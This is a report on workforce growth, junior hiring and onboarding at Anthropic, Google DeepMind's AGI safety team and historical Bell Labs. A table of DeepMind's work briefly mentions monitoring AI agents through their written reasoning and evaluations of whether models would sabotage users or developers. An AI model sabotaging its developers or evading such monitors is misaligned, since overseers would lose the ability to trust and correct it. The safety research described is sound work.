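A more senior staff does not necessarily share more context, because an engineer with 15 years' experience elsewhere is as new to Anthropic's past work as a graduate.

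### Agents, attention and judgment

In January 2026, Anthropic's core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer junior people. The teams that used Claude most had found it could do more and more of their coding and bug-hunting. One employee said Claude's improvement at performance engineering (making software run faster) "basically overnight changed what we were looking for." By April, engineering and research teams were giving junior jobs lower priority.

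The evidence that agents raise output is fairly good. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as having started in the first month with at least five agent sessions. In simplified form, their model is

code added by person i in month t = aᵢ + bₜ + d × (1 if the person has started using agents, otherwise 0) + error.

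The term aᵢ allows for some engineers always writing more code than others, and bₜ for anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a product launch. After accounting for both, d is the extra code that goes with using agents, and it was large and statistically significant. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers chose when to start using agents. If many started just as they began a project that needed a lot of code, d would be too high.

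They also checked whether the extra code was worse by comparing code that the same person wrote by hand and with an agent, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two kinds about equally often. Code is still an imperfect measure of progress, particularly in research, where an engineer can write a lot of code for an experiment that wasn't worth running.

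More agents also mean more for people to read. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read one week's output of more than 6 million words, and a week has only 168 hours (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Even in legal, policy and trust work, reading a week's output would take 26 hours.

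Agents therefore spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to answer. They are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

Staff have responded by building tools to manage their agents, writing standing instructions for them and having one agent review another's work. This "meta-work" grew from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring, according to an automatic classifier run on 2,000 short summaries.

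Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, objects that the study never considers whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A team could run fewer agents and read their output more carefully. The criticism is fair, and a safety team has more reason than most to do so, because a mistake it overlooks in a test could make a dangerous model look safe.

Even if human attention is scarce, managers say hiring junior people helps less than hiring senior ones, because junior people are less likely to notice when an agent has gone wrong. Interviewers' scorecards for the thousands of people hired since 2024 fit this. In technical hiring, comments on autonomy and judgment became more common and comments on specialist knowledge less common, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%. The scorecards cover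 only people who got the job, so they don't show whether Anthropic rejected more candidates for poor judgment.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, his reasoning is that an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

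Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), partly supports Clark. It analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. But people in every major occupation completed coding tasks, so a user doesn't have to be a senior engineer to get useful results.

A manager can use the onboarding formula to compare hiring a newcomer with directing agents. A newcomer produces p and takes up m of an experienced colleague's time, so each hour of that time yields p/m hours of work. In the earlier example, that is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.7, in the first months and 0.8/0.1, or 8, once the newcomer is trained. If an hour spent directing agents yields 2 hours of work, a junior hire is a worse use of a senior person's time at first but a much better one later. A manager who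 expects the yield from agents to pass 8 before the newcomer is trained will not hire. But newcomers use agents too, so their p should rise as the agents improve, and a manager who overlooks this will hire too few of them.

### Was it AI or a maturing company?

Growing companies normally add salespeople and accountants faster than engineers. Wilmers and colleagues give this as one reason the technical share of staff fell, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026). They add that coding tools let non-technical employees build software themselves. The normal hiring pattern is probably enough to explain a drop of five percentage points in a company whose sales grew so fast.

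The company's maturity explains junior hiring less well. If maturity alone made Anthropic prefer experienced people, the same shift should have appeared in non-technical jobs, but juniors still make up about a quarter of those hires. Junior numbers also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This is consistent with AI being the cause, though experience may also matter more in those jobs.

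When asked about AI in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of it. That could mean they were hiring fewer people at every level.

Anthropic had reasons besides AI to choose senior people. Dario Amodei said in November 2024, more than a year before the discussions of January 2026, that the company was concentrating on them. Its shares have since become very valuable, which makes experienced people easier to attract. A company that triples in a year will also be short of staff to supervise beginners. These reasons could account for much of the decline during 2025. AI is the more likely cause of the sharp fall in junior postings after December, because little else is known to have changed so suddenly then.

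The cause of the extra meetings is even harder to identify. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which they have to discuss with one another. But a company with three times as many people has more teams to coordinate and more newcomers to brief, so it would probably hold more meetings anyway.

Amodei has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). The evidence for anything like this in the wider economy is still weak. Anthropic found only suggestive signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no systematic rise in unemployment in those occupations. Peter McCrory, who worked on both that analysis and the October study, took much the same view in July, according to Fortune (2026).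 Anthropic may be ahead of other employers or just unusual.

### When newcomers ask Claude first

An earlier study gives more evidence of how agents affect onboarding. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The models they used were also much weaker than today's.

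Many interviewees now took their questions to Claude before a colleague. One employee said they asked far more questions than before, but took 80 to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came to them less often, but admitted that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their team worked together.

This should reduce the onboarding load. Suppose a newcomer takes up 30% of a colleague's time at first, half of it on questions, and sends 85% of those questions to Claude instead. Then m falls from 0.3 to about 0.17. In the example of 20 experienced staff and 10 newcomers, output in the first months becomes 20 + 10 × (0.2 − 0.17) = 20.3 instead of 19, so it no longer dips at first.

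But a newcomer who asks a colleague how to set up an experiment may hear that another team tried it and why it failed, or the colleague may realize that the newcomer has misunderstood the project's purpose. Claude can draw only on what somebody has written down or what the newcomer thinks to tell it. One engineer described a "cold start problem" in which they knew a lot about their team's code that Claude did not, and explaining it could take longer than doing the task.

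Agents now work inside Anthropic's Slack channels, so they can probably find much more of this history than they could in 2025, which makes written records more valuable. A newcomer's agent can find out why a team dropped a line of research a year earlier if the team explained its reasons on Slack instead of settling the matter over lunch.

Some engineers also worried that they were learning less from their work. Someone who spends a day tracking down a bug reads a lot of unrelated code and slowly learns how the system fits together, but they lose that chance to learn when Claude goes straight to the bug. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on it.

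Experienced staff can rely on what they already know. One senior engineer said they used AI mainly where they already knew what the answer should look like, and that someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like something "a very talented junior engineer might propose", and it took experience to see the danger. Others did not think skills were a problem. Some felt they learned faster because they could try more ideas, and one doubted that programmers would ever need the old skills again.

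### What this means for safety jobs

Safety teams have probably changed in the same direction as the rest of Anthropic. Many safety researchers do the same kind of experimental work as other researchers, and research teams were among those that made junior hiring a lower priority in April. In the 2025 study, the Alignment & Safety team used Claude Code for front-end development more than any other team, often to build visual displays of its data, though this was only 7.5% of the team's use of the tool. A researcher might once have asked an engineer to build those displays, or gone without them.

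The effect probably differs between safety jobs. In 2025, staff were most willing to delegate work they could easily check. An interpretability researcher can often easily check the code for an experiment, so a team needs fewer people to write it. In alignment research, the hard part may be deciding whether a method made a model safer or only taught it to pass the test. That takes the judgment that managers say they want and that beginners most need to practice.

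Jobs in safeguards, the systems that block dangerous uses of a model, rely more on ordinary engineering. MATS Research found that labs fill many product safety jobs with their own engineers. Such transfers may become more common, because Anthropic now prefers to move employees whose work AI has taken over into new roles instead of letting them go. One of its design teams used to write the greetings in Claude's app. In spring 2026 it built a system to guide agents that write product text, then moved on to writing prompts and evaluations for models. Evaluations are also a large part of safety work, and these designers came to them from nontechnical jobs.

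Weapons-risk analysts are a likely exception to the move away from specialist knowledge. Deciding whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent requires knowledge of chemistry that good general judgment can't replace. Few of these specialists will have worked in AI before, so their onboarding has to cover the models.

Job titles are a poor guide to these changes. OpenAI's oldest adverts for safety researchers have stayed up for years, though the work itself must have changed a great deal.

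### Where research leads will come from

Hochstein mainly worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, since senior engineers have to start as junior ones. An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) made a similar point about the earlier study, warning that junior engineers could lose the supervised apprenticeship they need.

Anthropic still hires 15 junior technical staff a month, but that may be too few for a company of its size. If one in ten becomes a research or engineering lead after five years, the 180 hired each year would supply 18 leads a year from about 2031. At one lead for every ten technical staff, Anthropic would need about 300 leads today, and it would have to replace 30 a year if 10% of them left annually. Even if it stopped growing, it would have to find the other 12 elsewhere.

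A rich company can hire people who are already trained, but someone else has to train them first. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute need the same people and pay much less. Each employer saves time by leaving the training to others. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo was already complaining about this in 2023, before coding agents worked well.

People who expect AI to take over most research within a few years may see no reason to plan for 2031, since a shortage of human leads would then hardly matter. But if they are wrong, money won't fix the shortage quickly, because a lead takes years to train. Keeping some junior posts open reduces that risk at little cost. The company's workforce measures, including share ownership and an early-warning system for jobs at risk, protect people who already work there, and Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of them directly addresses the slowdown in junior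 hiring.

Fellowships and training programs fill part of the gap. A few people advance very quickly through them, as Andrew Draganov did at Arcadia Impact. Fellows may not appear in a company's employment records, so a lab could be training more beginners than its share of junior employees suggests.

But a fellow needs as much of a mentor's time as a junior employee does, perhaps more, because the fellow leaves just as p begins to exceed m. MATS Research heard that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently, and learning to lead research takes longer still. A person has to choose a problem, find out a year later that it was the wrong one, and have a colleague nearby who can explain why. A lab could offer more of this experience by turning some fellowships into two-year junior posts, each with a named research lead who has time set aside for mentoring.

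## Google DeepMind: from a small London laboratory to a large safety staff

DeepMind, the London company that became Google DeepMind, has had a team working on the safety of AGI since 2016. The team has lasted through a merger, several changes of research direction and the departure of some well-known members. In August 2024 it had 30 to 50 people, nearly twice as many as at the start of 2023. DeepMind as a whole had grown much faster in its early days.

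### From 70 people to 700

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. They wanted to give researchers a university's freedom and a start-up's focus, and one of their models was Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Rohin Shah, who now leads the safety team, writes in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025) that hardly anyone outside FHI and MIRI worked on AGI safety at the time. He adds that the founders cared about safety even though an interest in AGI could damage a researcher's reputation.

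Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis later said it had about 100 people at the time, but a company job listing implies 70 in the middle of that year. DeepMind had about 350 staff in December 2016 and more than 700 a year later, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. Growth from 70 to 350 in two and a half years averages 90% a year. At that rate, close to half the staff at any time would have been hired within the past year, and about half at the end of 2017, after the staff doubled.

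Google paid for DeepMind's growth, so DeepMind could hire for years ahead without having to sell a product or renew a grant. In 2016 it spent £104.8 million on staff and related costs, or about £300,000 for each person employed at the end of the year. Its income that year was £40 million, all from projects for Google.

DeepMind recruited heavily from European universities. A former employee told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that DeepMind had "bought academia". By the end of 2017 more than 400 of its 700 staff had PhDs. People with PhDs know how to run an experiment, so they need less supervision than Redwood's early recruits did. But they are used to choosing their own problems, so a laboratory that hires many of them may struggle to get 20 people to work on the same problem.

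### Strike teams and AlphaGo

By 2017 DeepMind had sorted its researchers into four main groups. One worked on neuroscience, and another, called "frontiers", was full of physicists and mathematicians who tested speculative ideas. DeepMind formed temporary "strike teams" for projects that looked promising, and researchers reported their progress every two months. ArnoldIT's *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (2017) relays these details from a Financial Times report. DeepMind also employed programme managers so that research leads did not have to do all the project coordination themselves.

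A strike team built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go. David Silver and Aja Huang, who had worked on computer Go before joining DeepMind, began with a very small group. In December 2014 they published an early result with Chris Maddison of the University of Toronto and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. The four had trained a neural network to predict expert players' moves. Without looking ahead, it beat GnuGo, a conventional Go program, in 97% of games.

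DeepMind then put more people on the project. The paper that introduced AlphaGo in January 2016 had 20 authors. They included people who built the neural networks, wrote the search through possible moves, and built the system for testing new versions. Some authors only advised, so the list is a rough guide to the size of the team. If DeepMind had grown steadily since mid-2014, it had about 190 people by then, so even its most famous project used only about a tenth of its staff.

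Two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. DeepMind then retired it from competition and said the team would move on to other problems.

DeepMind enlarged the AlphaGo team after four people had produced a strong result, whereas Redwood added people to its first project before it knew whether the method worked. DeepMind could also tell more easily whether more people helped, because it could check whether each new version of AlphaGo won more games than the last, a kind of clear measure that safety researchers rarely have.

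Temporary teams have another advantage in a laboratory where half the staff are new. When a team breaks up, its members return to different groups with what they learned, and they know whom to ask about it. This keeps some contact between groups that would otherwise have little reason to talk.

### The safety team adds about one person a month

The safety group began with a handful of people. A 2017 paper on simple environments for testing safety had eight authors, including Legg and Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI. By 2022 DeepMind had at least two safety teams, which advertised together in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment Team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting AI to do what people want when they find it hard to know what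 that is.

The two later combined into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August. When asked about the team's size in the paper's online discussion, one of the three said that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excludes people who worked on the safety of current products.

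Together, the two increases made the team 1.9 times as large (1.39 × 1.37) in about 20 months. It therefore had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023 and added roughly one person a month. If nobody left, then in August 2024 about 35% of the team had been there for less than a year, and median tenure was a little over 20 months.

This is a moderate pace. The team took 20 months to double, while Redwood had planned to double every six months, and Anthropic as a whole has recently grown by 170% a year. METR and MIRI grew by about a third a year, close to the DeepMind team's rate in 2023. The DeepMind team grew faster in early 2024, adding 37% in less than eight months, a rate of about 65% a year.

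In February 2025 Shah called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". He guessed that for increases of up to 25%, adding people would help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power. Beyond that, he warned, an extra person could make the team worse off if it grew quickly enough, which is when m exceeds p in the onboarding formula. The 25% figure is his intuition, and his own team had probably passed it the year before without obvious harm.

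No later count of the team seems to be public. If the team had kept growing by 39% a year, it would have had between 55 and 95 people by July 2026. The true figure may well be lower. In an interview published in June 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Olson's March 2026 tally of about 170 safety staff covers Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so it is consistent with a wide range of team sizes.

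Counting has also become harder because the work has spread. Frontier safety, which assesses whether Google's models could cause severe harm, mostly took place inside Shah's team in 2024. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that it now involves a huge number of teams across Google. They list seven areas of their own team's work:

| Area | Main work |
|---|---|
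| Agent control and monitorability | Monitoring AI agents, partly by reading their written reasoning |
| Deep alignment | Improving how Google trains its Gemini models, with methods that should also suit later ones |
| Interpretability | Using a model's internal activity to solve safety problems |
| Amplified oversight | Helping people judge AI work that is hard for them to check, mainly through debates between AI systems |
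| Alignment evaluations | Testing whether models would sabotage their users or developers |
| Frontier safety | Assessing severe risks and planning safeguards |
| Causal alignment | Working out an agent's goals and beliefs from its behavior |

### Choosing projects and people

The safety team still has some of the founders' mix of freedom and focus. Most people choose their own projects, but they have to find enough colleagues to join them and convince Shah that the work could plausibly reduce risk. Frontier safety is the main exception, because someone has to do each assessment. Shah guesses that his views settle about half of the team's priorities, through a mixture of authority, persuasion and deference, though he calls the number completely made up.

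This way of working helps newcomers learn what their colleagues know, since they can't start a project without hearing several colleagues' opinions of it. It probably works best at a moderate size. Shah can discuss every project himself with 40 people, but with 200, someone else would have to approve most of them, and newcomers would learn his judgment secondhand.

The team also supervises many researchers whom Google does not employ. In the year to February 2025, around 10 members mentored about 50 outside researchers, often through MATS, and the work led to about 25 papers. If each researcher took half a day of a mentor's time per week for three months, the mentoring took 1.25 person-years in total, which is very little for 25 papers. Shah recommends this route for important work that doesn't benefit from being done inside Google. It adds nothing to headcount, and the team gets to know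 some possible recruits long before it has a vacancy. Former mentees now work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Since 2024 the team has needed more people who can put known methods into practice. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team mostly knows what to do, and that the hard part is doing it without damaging anything else in the model. A change that makes Gemini safer may unexpectedly make it slower, or worse in some language. He therefore wants more software engineers, and people who would rather deploy an obvious improvement than write a clever paper about the ideal one. One hiring round was for a new applied interpretability team that would use models' internal activity to make products safer.

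In July 2026 the team advertised a single broad role for engineers and scientists. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say they prefer to find excellent people and then adapt the team to them, though the team's continuing duties now make that harder. All engineering interviews allow coding agents, and Farquhar and Shah expect most applicants who don't use one to fail. Applicants don't have to be experienced researchers. But Google's listing for the London job, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), required three years of experience in software or machine learning, so new graduates have little chance, much as at Anthropic.

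Selection usually takes at least two months. AI-written applications have made it more laborious, and Shah said this made open hiring rounds less likely. In one round the team included a trick question to catch these applications, but perhaps 5% of the applicants who wrote their own also fell for it.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California. Hassabis said in the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023) that they needed to work faster, collaborate better and simplify how they made decisions. In a 2019 company post, he had described DeepMind as an established scientific organization, no longer a tiny start-up. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, he argued after the merger that it had to return to those roots,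 and Google began to release models much more often.

Researchers lost some freedom to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Current and former researchers said it had become much harder to get a paper approved. The company replied that its policies still let its teams publish and contribute to research elsewhere.

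The safety team has kept publishing, but selectively. Shah and Farquhar report dozens of results from the past two years, including some that reflect badly on Gemini. They also say that most of their work on safeguards is unpublished, as are their recent experiments on debate. In the 2024 discussion, Shah explained that some of this work offers little material for a paper because it involves putting a known method into a product, even though doing so takes a lot of effort.

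The turn to products also changed what the team studies. It used to avoid working on the problems of current Gemini models, because that took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Now it works closely with the Gemini developers. Shah and Farquhar explain that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over. That is a good scientific reason, and it also suits Google. They admit that their earlier focus on the future made them late to some useful work on present models, which suggests they had grounds for the change even without any pressure.

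### A difficult summer in 2026

In 2026, Google missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three current Google DeepMind employees and one former employee described low morale and burnout. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to low morale, but also to the money rivals offered and the hope of getting shares before those companies went public.

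In August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that Google was gradually absorbing DeepMind and moving power from London to its headquarters. Google denied this, saying DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London.

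Later that month, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into its global affairs department. Critics feared that the team would lose its independence and access to the information it needs to spot threats. It is unclear whether the move affected anyone in Shah's team, which was still hiring as part of DeepMind in July.

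At least one researcher left the safety team over Google's military work. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner had been on the safety team for more than two years and had helped invent a way of steering a model by changing its internal activity. He argued against the deal inside the company and tried to enlist chief scientist Jeff Dean, then resigned in June.

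### Why the team has lasted

Steady growth probably helped the safety team last, but other cases in this report suggest it can't be the main reason. MIRI's research staff grew at a similar pace, but MIRI gave up the work it had hired them for. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only about 20 people when it broke up. DeepMind as a whole roughly doubled in size every year from 2014 to 2017 and produced AlphaGo during that time.

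Google's money explains more, since the safety team didn't have to raise funds when FTX collapsed. Shah wrote in 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of computing power, whereas members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had complained of a shortage. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team. But OpenAI was also rich, so money can't be the whole explanation either.

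The clearest difference from OpenAI is that the people in charge stayed. Legg, a co-founder who cared about AGI safety from the beginning, was the team's executive sponsor in 2025 and led the company's AGI Safety Council. Shah was running the Alignment Team's successor four years after that team's hiring post. The team lost leading researchers, including Leike to OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving to Britain's AI Security Institute, but never all its leaders at once.

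In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, the pattern-sorting method that Leo Gao's group at OpenAI had applied to GPT-4. The results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing, so they moved most of their effort to other work. Redwood and Conjecture both lost many of their interpretability staff during similar changes of direction. There is no sign of a similar exodus at Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda led both the old work and the new. His researchers also had other useful work to do, because Google needed detectors that read Gemini's internal activity to identify misuse, and they helped build them.

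Being part of a large company has slowed the team somewhat. Shah concedes that bureaucracy sometimes blocks things for silly reasons, but says it mostly causes delays, during which people can work on other projects. As a rough check, he noted that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, though Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. He called the comparison very crude. It ignores the papers' quality and all unpublished work, and he was recruiting when he made it.

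### Advice without a veto

The safety team can't stop Google from training or releasing a model. Shah told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory. If he thinks a launch is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against it, but Pichai's decision is final. Dragan used to be head of safety and now helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. That gives her more influence over the model than a head of safety would normally have, and also makes her partly responsible for finishing it.

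Shah dislikes the idea of a veto because it assumes the safety team and the company are enemies. In his view, Google cares about safety but can make only a few changes at a time, since each one may interfere with a hundred other requirements. He therefore thinks outsiders will best predict the company's behavior by treating it as apathetic, and that they should bring a specific fix and show that it won't hurt anything else. This is believable for ordinary disagreements, in which both sides want a safe model and argue about priorities, but it is less reassuring when a launch is worth billions and the evidence of danger is uncertain.

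Working inside Google has also given a small team influence across the company. The team led the writing of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling severe risks from all its most advanced models. A reader of the 2024 discussion was alarmed that the first version contained only plans to make plans, with no commitments. In the later interview, Shah responds that research changes too fast for firm promises and that companies can always get out of them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge supports his second point. Shah trusts Google's statements more than other companies' because Google is so reluctant to promise anything.

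A broken promise can help employees by giving them something definite to object to. In February 2025 Google removed a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The decision angered many engineers, and Nolan traces the union campaign at DeepMind's London office to it. The organizers launched the campaign in May 2026, after the Pentagon deal, to win back some influence. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

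Shah would rather rely on outside auditors who have time, expertise and good access to the company. METR or the AI Security Institute could audit Google's models, and neither depends on Google to pay its staff. But an auditor who checks whether a model is safe to release would have had no say over the contract that made Turner leave.

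## Bell Labs: research inside an organization of thousands

Bell Labs, which DeepMind's founders took as one of their models, was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network. Its scientists built the first transistor in 1947. It later employed up to 25,000 people, most of whom worked on telephone equipment. The researchers who made it famous were a small minority.

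### Slow growth to 25,000 people

Bell Labs was large from the start. When AT&T created it in 1925, it took over the engineering department of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company. That department had had a research branch since 1911. Hoddeson reports in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs* that the vacuum-tube department alone had almost 200 people by 1930.

The economist Richard Nelson put Bell Labs' staff at about 11,000 around 1960. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, gives about 15,000 for the late 1960s and 25,000 for the early 1980s. According to notes of an interview with Gertner published by SIGCIS, a group of computing historians, the staff peaked at 15,000, of whom 1,200 had PhDs. That 8% share may well be right, but 15,000 was not the peak, because the staff kept growing for more than a decade after the late 1960s.

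Basic research was a small part of Bell Labs. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) reports that a third of the staff were scientists and engineers, and that only about 15% of those, some 500 people, worked in the research department. They made up less than 5% of all staff, and some of the 500 had practical goals.

Bell Labs' staff grew by about 4% a year between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. If 5% of staff also left each year and Bell Labs replaced them, newcomers made up about 8% of the staff and median tenure was about eight years. Each newcomer then had about 11 longer-serving colleagues to learn from. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, newcomers outnumber longer-serving staff.

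### Kelly's division of labor

Mervin Kelly, a physicist, became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936 and was its president from 1951 to 1959. He explained how it was organized to the Royal Society in London in 1950, and in other talks and articles. Pierce quotes him at length in *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975).

Kelly divided the technical work into three areas. The first, research and "fundamental development", had no schedule. In fundamental development, staff worked out what engineers would need to know before they could turn a discovery into equipment. The second area was systems engineering, where about 10% of the technical staff decided which new equipment was worth developing, what it had to do and what it could cost. Engineers in the third area then developed the equipment on a schedule. They built a laboratory model, tested an improved version in the field and prepared a final design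 for Western Electric to manufacture.

People who changed jobs carried knowledge between these areas. Systems engineers mostly came from research, development or telephone operations, because they had to understand all three. Researchers who preferred practical work could move into fundamental development. In 1943 Kelly proposed branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, where engineers could finish a design alongside the people who would make it. The branches kept the central sites from getting too large.

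The Nike antiaircraft missile shows how the areas worked together. Systems engineers found that Bell Labs already knew enough to build it, except in one aspect of radar. Researchers filled that gap before development began. Kelly had seen other military projects do research and development at the same time to finish sooner, and he thought this had slowed them down.

He also didn't want researchers to develop their own discoveries. In the Royal Society lecture, quoted in Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, he warned that scientists who did so would lose touch with their field, and that many would eventually become unproductive. A separate administrative staff prepared budgets and ran the workshops and typing services, so research leads had more time for science.

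The arrangement depended heavily on Kelly, who held the areas together by force of personality. Pierce, who worked under him, warns that under weaker leadership researchers can drift from the organization's purpose, systems engineers can lose touch with current research, and administrators can put tidy budgets ahead of what scientists need. Kelly's temper frightened many people, and the managers directly below him were reportedly chosen because they could tolerate it and protect everyone else from it. One admirer thought nobody else could get away with behaving that way.

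### How newcomers learned the work

Bell Labs found many of its early scientists through one professor. In 1910 Frank Jewett, later its first president, needed an amplifier for coast-to-coast telephone calls. He asked his friend Robert Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, to recommend one to three of his best students. Millikan sent Harold Arnold, who improved the vacuum tube enough to amplify the calls. Kelly also came from Millikan's laboratory. AI safety groups that rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues recruit in much the same way and run the same risk of hiring people who all think alike.

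Kelly did much of his best hiring during the Depression, when few other employers could afford physicists. By one historian's count, American industry had only four research openings for them in 1937. When Kelly met William Shockley at MIT, he called New York for permission to make an offer, and Shockley had to decide on the spot.

Staff also taught one another. They held talks on new science from 1919, and by the 1920s visitors such as Erwin Schrödinger were giving some of them. In 1932 Bell Labs cut the working week to four days, and several people used the free time to study quantum physics. Shockley and about ten colleagues later met every week for more than four years to discuss new books on the quantum theory of solids. One staff member recalled reading a chapter a week, doing all the problems and correcting one another's answers.

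After the war, Kelly thought universities weren't preparing engineers well enough for modern communications. In 1948 he started in-house courses in physics, chemistry, mathematics and electronics, which staff called "Kelly College". University teachers gave some of them. Courses like these reduce the work of onboarding each newcomer, because one teacher can explain something to 30 people at once. But they suit knowledge that changes slowly, and they're only worth running if an organization hires a lot of people every year.

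Newcomers could ask about everything else. Nelson found that researchers were free to drop their own work and help a colleague if the problem seemed interesting and important. He doesn't describe any duty to answer questions, and he admits he found few specific examples. New scientists had less freedom than senior ones to choose their own subjects, so someone was supervising them.

Kelly planned the buildings at Murray Hill, New Jersey, to make people meet. According to Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation*, the hallways were long so that physicists, metallurgists and engineers would keep running into one another. This probably helped the few hundred researchers who worked there, but it can't have done much for thousands of engineers at other sites.

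### The group that built the transistor

Telephone signals fade over long distances. In the 1940s AT&T boosted them with vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and short-lived. Kelly hoped for an amplifier made from a solid material. In January 1945 Bell Labs authorized a group to research the physics of solids, led jointly by Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. Its budget was about $500,000 a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists.

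Fewer than half of them worked with Shockley on semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. The core of this subgroup was six people. Four were physicists, whose dates at Bell Labs come from AIP, the American Institute of Physics:

| Physicist | Main role | At Bell Labs |
|---|---|---|
| William Shockley | Theory, leadership | 1936–1954 |
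| John Bardeen | Theory | 1945–1951 |
| Walter Brattain | Experiments | 1929–1967 |
| Gerald Pearson | Experiments | 1929–1960 |

The other two members were Robert Gibney, a physical chemist, and Hilbert Moore, an expert on circuits. PBS reports that Brattain, Pearson and Gibney transferred from elsewhere in Bell Labs, while Bardeen was a new hire. Bardeen had known Shockley since graduate school. At least four of the new group's six members already knew Bell Labs and its earlier work on semiconductors.

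Shockley first tried to control the current in a piece of semiconductor with an external electric field. This should have amplified a signal, but the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated. Bardeen suggested that electrons were getting trapped at the surface, where they could not carry current. He and Brattain ran experiments to test this, and in one of them they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal. Current through one contact increased the current through the other, which gave them an amplifier that worked on a different principle from the one they were looking for.

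They demonstrated this first transistor in December 1947. While working out how to explain it, the group realized that much of the current was carried by a small number of charges opposite in kind to the majority. Shockley used this to design a sturdier transistor, which Bell Labs had working reliably by 1951.

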